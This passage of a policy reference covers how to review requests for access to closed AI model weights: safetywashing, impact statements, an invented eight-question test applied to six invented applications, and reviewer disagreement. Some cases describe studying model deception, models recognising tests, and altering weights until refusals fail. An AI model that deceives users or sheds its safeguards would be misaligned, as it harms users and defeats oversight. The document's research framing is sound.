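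| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Recognising moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Treating demographic groups equally | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting prompts written to defeat refusals | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |

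A high correlation means that a benchmark mostly ranks models by general ability. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so the first three benchmarks in the table worked much like capability tests. Around half of the safety benchmarks had this problem. A negative correlation means that more capable models tended to do worse, as they did on sycophancy.

Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety. They suggest this happens partly because researchers describe their work as safety research to appeal to funders. Applicants for access to model weights would have a similar incentive.

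These figures are from 2024, and current models might produce different ones. Ren and colleagues recommend repeating the measurements as training methods change. Some of the 26 models belong to the same families, so they provide less evidence than 26 unrelated models would. The study did not cover interpretability, which lacked established benchmarks.

A property that correlates highly with capability can still be important. Users are better off with a model that avoids misconceptions, even if it does so only because it knows more. But developers will probably improve such a property anyway as they build more capable models, so a project devoted to it may add little.

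A benchmark that misleads in comparisons between models can still be useful for comparing two versions of the same model. Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, which measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from the truth. Its correlation with accuracy across chat models was 95.5%, but it can still help show whether a new method makes a single model's confidence more realistic.

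Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will consistently make such comparisons voluntarily, because researchers have often ignored similar norms. Reviewers who control access could make the comparison a condition of approval. If a team claimed that its method would make a model more honest, reviewers could ask how the team would distinguish greater honesty from greater knowledge.

### How AI researchers describe benefit and harm

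Reviewers would also have to rely on what applicants write about the effects of their work. In 2020, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS required authors to describe the possible effects of their work on society, good and bad. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analysed the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, and about 10% of authors effectively declined to write one, rising to 25% in theoretical research.

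The statements leaned towards benefits, with an average of 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative". This is a crude measure, since an author can describe a benefit to hospitals without using any such word. But Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read 300 of the statements and found a similar pattern. Some authors mentioned only benefits, and others added a brief warning near the end.

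One team argued that misuse was unlikely because its method "does not introduce a radical new capability". Reviewers of requests for weight access would probably see this argument often. The argument is good if the team can show that others can already do the same thing just as easily. But a method that makes an existing attack much easier could do a lot of harm without being radically new.

NeurIPS gave authors little reason to write more. The official guidance was short, and the conference told authors that it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement. Most of the 50 researchers in a survey had spent less than two hours on their statements. In 2021, the conference replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist that included a question on whether authors had discussed negative impacts.

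The conference also had an ethics review that could affect whether it accepted a paper. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), ethics advisers assessed 13 papers that had strong technical reviews but had raised ethical concerns. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data. These cases suggest that authors will make changes when acceptance depends on it, although 13 selected papers cannot show how common ethical problems are in AI research.

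But by then the authors had already done the research. Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review takes place earlier, before applicants to a university funding programme receive any money. Applicants must describe their project's risks to society and how they will reduce them. Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who ran the review, reported in 2021 that dual use was among the most common concerns in the first 41 proposals. Of the researchers they surveyed, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design. Researchers may exaggerate this influence when the organisers ask, but at the proposal stage they can still change the design. A review of weight access should also take place before the work begins, and reviewers should ask about particular harms instead of general "impact".

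### An adapted test in eight questions

The following test is this reference's own construction. No developer or public body uses it.

1. Is the project's primary purpose to serve the public in at least one of the six adapted ways? Benefits to people in any country count. Calling the project "safety research" is not enough.
2. Who could use the findings, and for what? If the team is checking an existing claim, it only needs to identify the claim. If it is seeking basic understanding, it needs to explain what researchers would learn.
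3. Can the method answer the research question? A team that expects to make a model safer must explain how it will tell this apart from a general improvement in ability.
4. What is the least access that would be enough? The team must consider an open-weight model, queries, a reduced version of the model and supervised access before it asks for a copy of the weights.
5. What harm could the methods, the findings or an altered model do, and does the benefit justify the risk that remains after precautions? Damage to the developer's reputation does not count as harm.
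6. Could the model affect anything outside the test? If so, the team must explain how it will prevent this, who will monitor the test and who can stop it immediately.
7. Who will have access, and what interests do they have? The application must name everyone, show that they have the necessary skills and disclose who is paying for the work.
8. What will the team publish, and when? If it plans to leave out dangerous details, it must give a public reason.

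A project needs a satisfactory answer to every question, so an important purpose cannot make up for poor isolation. Reviewers can approve a project, ask for changes or refuse it, and should publish a short reason for each decision. If the only problem is that the team has asked for too much access, reviewers should offer less access instead of refusing.

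## The adapted test applied to six projects

The six applications in this section are invented. In each, a team asks for access to a closed model's weights. Reviewers judge the request first against the six UK public-good grounds, read literally and as if model weights were government records, and then against the eight questions of the adapted test. To keep the comparison simple, every team has the necessary skills and has declared its funding, and none of the models can use tools or reach the internet, so the questions about people and about effects outside the test don't determine any of the outcomes.

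### Signs of deception inside a model

A university team wants to know whether the activations of a frontier model, one of the most capable available, show when it is deceiving a user. The team has tried its method on an open-weight model and now asks for a copy of a more capable closed model.

Read literally, the UK grounds do not cover this project, because the ground on extending understanding applies only to social and economic trends or events. Without changing the research, the team could claim the ground on decisions that benefit society by adding one sentence saying that developers will use the findings to decide whether a model is safe to release.

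The adapted test accepts research into how models behave, so the decision depends on whether the method can answer the research question. A model may give a false answer by mistake, because it has learned the wrong fact, so comparing activations only during true and false answers might produce a detector of mistakes rather than deception. The team therefore plans to have the model play a car dealer who hides a fault described in the instructions, and to collect ordinary mistakes for comparison. A useful detector should respond when the model hides the fault but not when it makes a mistake. Even then, a model that lies on instruction may differ from one that lies unprompted, so the team should limit its claims accordingly.

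Reviewers approve the project but offer supervised access to the activations, because the method doesn't require a copy of the weights. The reviewers would send the application back if the team had no ordinary mistakes for comparison.

### A repeat of a published safety evaluation

A developer reports that its new model refused 97% of 1,000 requests for help with crimes. An independent team asks for the weights to check this figure. The project closely matches the wording of the UK ground on replicating and validating existing research, and the team does not have to show that the figure is suspicious.

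The project also passes the adapted test, but the question about the least access needed changes what the team gets. The team can count refusals in the model's answers without seeing the weights, but it needs the version that the developer tested. The public product may have a separate filter that blocks some requests before they reach the model, and the team would then be measuring the filter as well. Reviewers therefore approve queries to the tested version, without the filter, and refuse access to the weights.

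The team will repeat the original requests. It will also write 1,000 new ones, in case the developer trained the model on requests like the originals. If the true refusal rate for new requests were 94%, the team would detect the difference from 97% about nine times in ten with a sample of this size. The team would need supervised access to the weights if the developer's claim were about the model's activations or how the model behaves after further training.

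### How well safeguards survive changes to the weights

A research group wants to measure how much alteration a model's safeguards can withstand before the model stops refusing dangerous requests. The developer plans to release the weights in three months, after which anyone could try to alter them.

This project easily meets the UK ground on public policy, because governments are deciding how to treat open-weight models. The grounds do not require reviewers to consider that the group could end up with a model without safeguards and a method that works on other models, including ones already public.

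Under the adapted test, the decision depends on whether the benefit justifies that risk. The timing favours the group because the developer still has three months to strengthen the safeguards or cancel the release. After that, it can do neither for the copies people have downloaded. Reviewers approve the project if the group works in a secure environment and deletes the altered model when it finishes. The group may publish how well the safeguards held up, but not the method, and must publicly explain why it left the method out.

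If the developer had already committed to releasing the model unchanged, the project would carry the same risk with much less benefit, so reviewers should refuse it.

### A biological-risk evaluation for government only

A biosecurity laboratory wants to test whether a model could help someone without specialist training cause biological harm. It will give its report to one government department and publish nothing.

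The project meets the UK ground on public policy but would probably fail another condition. The UK Statistics Authority's 2018 criteria require researchers to make "all results or outcomes" openly available, so the laboratory would need an exemption. The draft in the Authority's *Consultation Regarding Proposed Changes to Research Accreditation Criteria* would allow researchers to omit details in exceptional cases. This would cover the dangerous parts of the report, but an entire report probably wouldn't count as "details".

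The adapted test's question about publication decides the case. The laboratory has good reason to keep its test questions and the model's answers secret, but less reason to hide that it tested the model. If the department alone knew about the testing, outsiders could not ask whether it had acted on the results, and the developer might not know that it had something to fix.

Reviewers send the application back and ask for two changes. The laboratory must report its findings to the developer, and it must publish a short statement giving the model version and the general conclusion. A statement that the model was dangerous could attract people who want to misuse it, so the laboratory may delay publication until the developer has dealt with the problem. If the department agrees, reviewers can approve the project.

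### A tool that makes models cheaper to run

A start-up has a tool that identifies the parts of a model that contribute least to its answers. Companies that run the model can remove those parts and spend less on computing. The start-up wants a closed model's weights to improve the tool, which it will sell without revealing how the tool works. It describes the project as interpretability research, which is accurate because the tool shows which parts of the model matter.

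The start-up's project fails both the UK grounds and the adapted test's question about primary purpose, because the start-up's primary purpose is to sell a product. It fails even though the UK criteria do not exclude companies and cheaper AI could benefit the economy. The start-up could also do most of this development on an open-weight model.

A related project would deserve approval. A company that removes parts of a model to save money might weaken the model's refusals without noticing. Suppose the start-up mainly wanted to find out whether this had happened to the cheaper version a developer offers its customers, and promised to publish the answer. The project would then serve the public, even if the start-up also hoped the publicity would help it sell the tool.

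### A search for interesting features

A doctoral student wants to explore the features of a closed model and write about the most interesting ones. A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to something recognisable, such as a city or a sarcastic tone.

The project fails under the UK grounds because the student is not studying a social trend, checking earlier research or informing a decision. The UK scheme's exploratory option would fit better, but it does not allow publication.

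Basic understanding is an acceptable purpose under the adapted test, but an applicant must explain what researchers would learn. "Interesting features" is too vague for reviewers to judge how much access the student needs or when the search should end. The reviewers refuse access to the closed model and suggest an open-weight one, which the student can use without permission.

The search may still be useful, since people who look without a plan sometimes find things nobody thought to look for. If the student found a feature in the open-weight model that becomes active whenever the model recognises a test, it would be worth checking whether the closed model has it too, and reviewers could approve supervised access for that.

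### The six decisions

| Invented application | UK grounds read literally | Adapted test | Deciding question | What would reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of deception | Fails, unless the team names a decision it will inform | Approve, with supervised access | Can the method answer the research question? | No ordinary mistakes for comparison |
| Repeat of a safety evaluation | Passes | Approve queries, refuse weights | What is the least access that would be enough? | A claim about activations or further training |
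| Strength of safeguards | Passes | Approve, with conditions | Does the benefit justify the remaining risk? | A developer that can no longer act on the findings |
| Biological-risk evaluation | Passes, but fails the publication rule without an exemption | Send back for changes | What will the team publish, and when? | Agreement to a short public statement |
| Cheaper models | Fails | Refuse | Is the primary purpose to serve the public? | A published study of whether cheaper versions lose safeguards |
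| Interesting features | Fails | Refuse, and suggest an open-weight model | What would researchers learn? | A specific feature to look for |

The deception study is the only project that fails under the UK grounds but is approved under the adapted test. The adapted test changes the terms of access more than it changes which projects are approved. None of the three approved teams can take away a copy of the weights, and the group testing safeguards cannot publish its method.

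These cases are easier than real ones would be, because each team describes its purpose honestly and the reviewers make no mistakes.

### When reviewers make mistakes

Suppose reviewers receive 100 applications, 10 of which are unsound and should be refused. All numbers in this example are invented. The reviewers approve 81 of the 90 sound applications (90%) and refuse 6 of the 10 unsound ones. Of the 85 projects they approve, 4 are unsound (4.7%), which is less than half the 10% share there would be without a test.

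However, they have also refused 15 projects, of which 9 are sound. This happens because sound applications are so much more common than unsound ones that even a low error rate affects many of them.

The reviewers have rejected 6 unsound projects and 9 sound ones. If nobody can revise and reapply, the test does more good than harm when the average unsound project would do more than 1.5 times (9 ÷ 6) as much harm as the average sound project would do good. That seems likely if an unsound project could lead to the theft of a model's weights, but less likely if it would only waste a few weeks of supervised computing time.

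Letting refused teams reapply would get most of the refused sound projects approved, but also some of the unsound ones. If every refused team reapplied once and had the same chance as before, reviewers would approve on average about 89 of the 90 sound projects and 6.4 of the 10 unsound ones. The unsound share of approved projects would rise to 6.7%. Reviewers should therefore look at what has changed since the first application instead of assessing the new one from scratch.

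### When applicants disguise their purpose

The start-up with the cost-cutting tool could learn from its refusal and submit something like the university team's deception study. It would ask for the same supervised access to activations, then use them to find parts of the model to remove. If most applicants with unsound projects did this well, reviewers might catch only 1 in 10:

| | No test | Honest applications | Disguised applications |
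|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 100 | 85 | 90 |
| Unsound projects among them | 10 (10%) | 4 (4.7%) | 9 (10%) |
| Refused | 0 | 15 | 10 |
| Sound projects among them | 0 | 9 | 9 |

With disguised applications, 9 of the 90 approved projects are unsound. This is the same share as before the test, because the reviewers now pass sound and unsound projects at the same rate. They refuse one unsound project and 9 sound ones, the same result they would get on average by refusing 10 applications at random.

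One in ten is a pessimistic assumption, not an estimate, used to show that the test depends on information the applicant cannot easily fake, such as a university's confirmation of the project or a record of earlier work on the same question.

A penalty for lying would help too. Under the UK Statistics Authority's criteria, a researcher can lose accreditation for dishonestly completing the application form or for failing to disclose information that could materially affect the process. The separate list of reasons for withdrawing a project's accreditation does not include dishonesty, so a version for model weights should add it. The penalty would deter a university group that expects to apply again more than a start-up that needs access only once.

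Withdrawal also comes too late if the applicant already has a copy of the weights. Under supervised access, staff might notice that a team supposedly studying deception keeps measuring computing costs, and could stop the work.

### Disagreement at a machine-learning conference

So far, the calculation has assumed that an application is either sound or unsound. In practice, two competent panels may disagree about which it is. The best evidence on how often this happens in AI research comes from the NeurIPS conference. In 2021, its organisers sent a random 10% of submitted papers to two independent committees, without telling the committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report the results for the 882 papers still under review when the first reviews came out:

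- The committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 papers, or 23.0%. If both had chosen at random at the same acceptance rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1%.
- Of the papers one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%.
- Of the papers one committee rejected, the other accepted 14.9%.

A smaller experiment at the same conference in 2014 had found disagreement on 25.9% of 166 papers. According to *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026), these two experiments are still the only direct measurements of how a machine-learning conference's decisions would change with different reviewers. Huang, an independent researcher, used public review scores to estimate the figure for another conference, ICLR, from 2017 to 2025. The estimates ranged from 20% to 25%, with no robust trend. This suggests that the NeurIPS result was not specific to one year, although Huang's method understated disagreement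 when tested against the 2021 experiment with four reviewers per paper.

The finding that half of the accepted papers would change does not carry over to access decisions. NeurIPS accepted about a quarter of its papers, so its committees had to choose among many that were good enough. A panel deciding on access can approve every project that meets the conditions. After the 2021 experiment, the organisers asked the senior reviewers of disputed papers what had happened, and 48% of the answers were that the paper was borderline. Some of that disagreement would disappear without a limit on places.

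Other disagreements at NeurIPS arose because one committee found a serious flaw, such as an incorrect proof, that the other missed. Reviewers of access requests could also miss a flaw in a team's plan to isolate a model.

When reviewers approve most applications, disagreement affects a larger share of refusals than of approvals. Suppose two panels each approve 85 of 100 applications, as in the calculation for honest applicants. By chance alone, they would disagree on 25.5. The NeurIPS committees disagreed about a third less often than chance would predict, and if the access panels did equally well, they would disagree on about 17. Each panel would then have approved about 8 of the other's 15 refusals, which is more than half, and refused about a tenth of the other's 85 approvals. The estimate is rough, because the NeurIPS committees accepted only about 23% of the papers in the experiment,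 but it is a good reason to let refused applicants ask for a different panel. The UK appeals process does not offer this to people who merely disagree with the judgement.

The NeurIPS committees agreed even less about which papers needed an ethics review. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other 22, with only 3 in common. The numbers are small, and reviewers were unsure what they were supposed to flag. Panel members who have to answer a specific question about harm for every project should agree more often than reviewers who raise a concern only if one occurs to them.

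### Disagreement about ethics and danger

UK research ethics committees are a closer comparison, because they decide whether a study is acceptable and do not rank it against others. Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016), in *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, sent the same proposal to 12 committees. The proposed trial would compare two ways of feeding premature babies during blood transfusions, both already in common use. Babies would take part unless their parents opted out. Nine committees approved the trial and three refused it, all because they considered opt-out consent invalid. Two of the 12 committees picked at random would have had a 41% chance of reaching opposite decisions.

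This is higher than the NeurIPS figure, but it comes from a single proposal. The researchers wanted to test whether four of its features were acceptable, and they defended those features when committees objected. A typical application would probably cause less disagreement.

*Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) analyses two further exercises, in which committees knew that others were reviewing the same study. Of 15 committees that considered a trial of Chinese herbal medicine, nine gave a provisional opinion, which asks for changes, and six gave an unfavourable one. Of 20 that considered a study of sleeping boxes for babies, 15 gave a provisional opinion and five an unfavourable one. The committees could not question the researchers, who might have answered some of the objections.

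The committees also gave different reasons. They raised 130 different points about the herbal medicine trial, but only eight came up in more than half of the committees. An applicant who satisfied one committee might therefore have had to make different changes for another. With the adapted test's eight questions, panels considering access to model weights would at least discuss the same subjects, although they might still answer the questions differently.

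Clearer rules can settle some disagreements. Gale and colleagues concluded that committees needed guidance on opt-out consent. Similarly, a rule on when results may go only to government would help panels treat the biological-risk evaluation consistently. But rules also need interpretation. In *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*, Lawson, Rahimzadeh and colleagues (2024) surveyed 35 members of committees that control access to genetic data. Of these, 29% named different interpretations of the terms as a common cause of delay, and 71% named incomplete applications, which a better form could partly prevent.

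The committees in this survey also settled disagreements in different ways. Of the members who answered, 41% said their committee required unanimity, as the UK Panel does for decisions by correspondence, and another 41% said it required a majority. The same split of opinion could therefore lead to approval by one committee and refusal by another.

Rules will help least with the question of how dangerous a project is. In *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (Greene, Alexanian and Palmer, 2025), 18 experienced reviewers assessed up to four real student projects in biology. Between 8 and 11 of them rated each project's risk of misuse on a five-point scale. For some projects, the ratings covered four of the five points, even though the reviewers had read the same material and worked through the same questions. They also disagreed about what the teams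 should do to reduce the risk. Their estimates of how much current synthetic biology research could be misused ranged from 3% to 100%.

These experts worked alone, and discussion might have brought their views closer. But as Greene and colleagues point out, a small group may not include the full range of opinion, so panels at different institutions could still apply different standards. The study of how well safeguards survive alteration would face this problem. One panel might think criminals already know equally good methods, while another might see a serious new danger. Both panels should record how likely they think misuse is and what evidence would change their minds, so a later panel can see whether they disagreed about the facts or about how much risk to accept.
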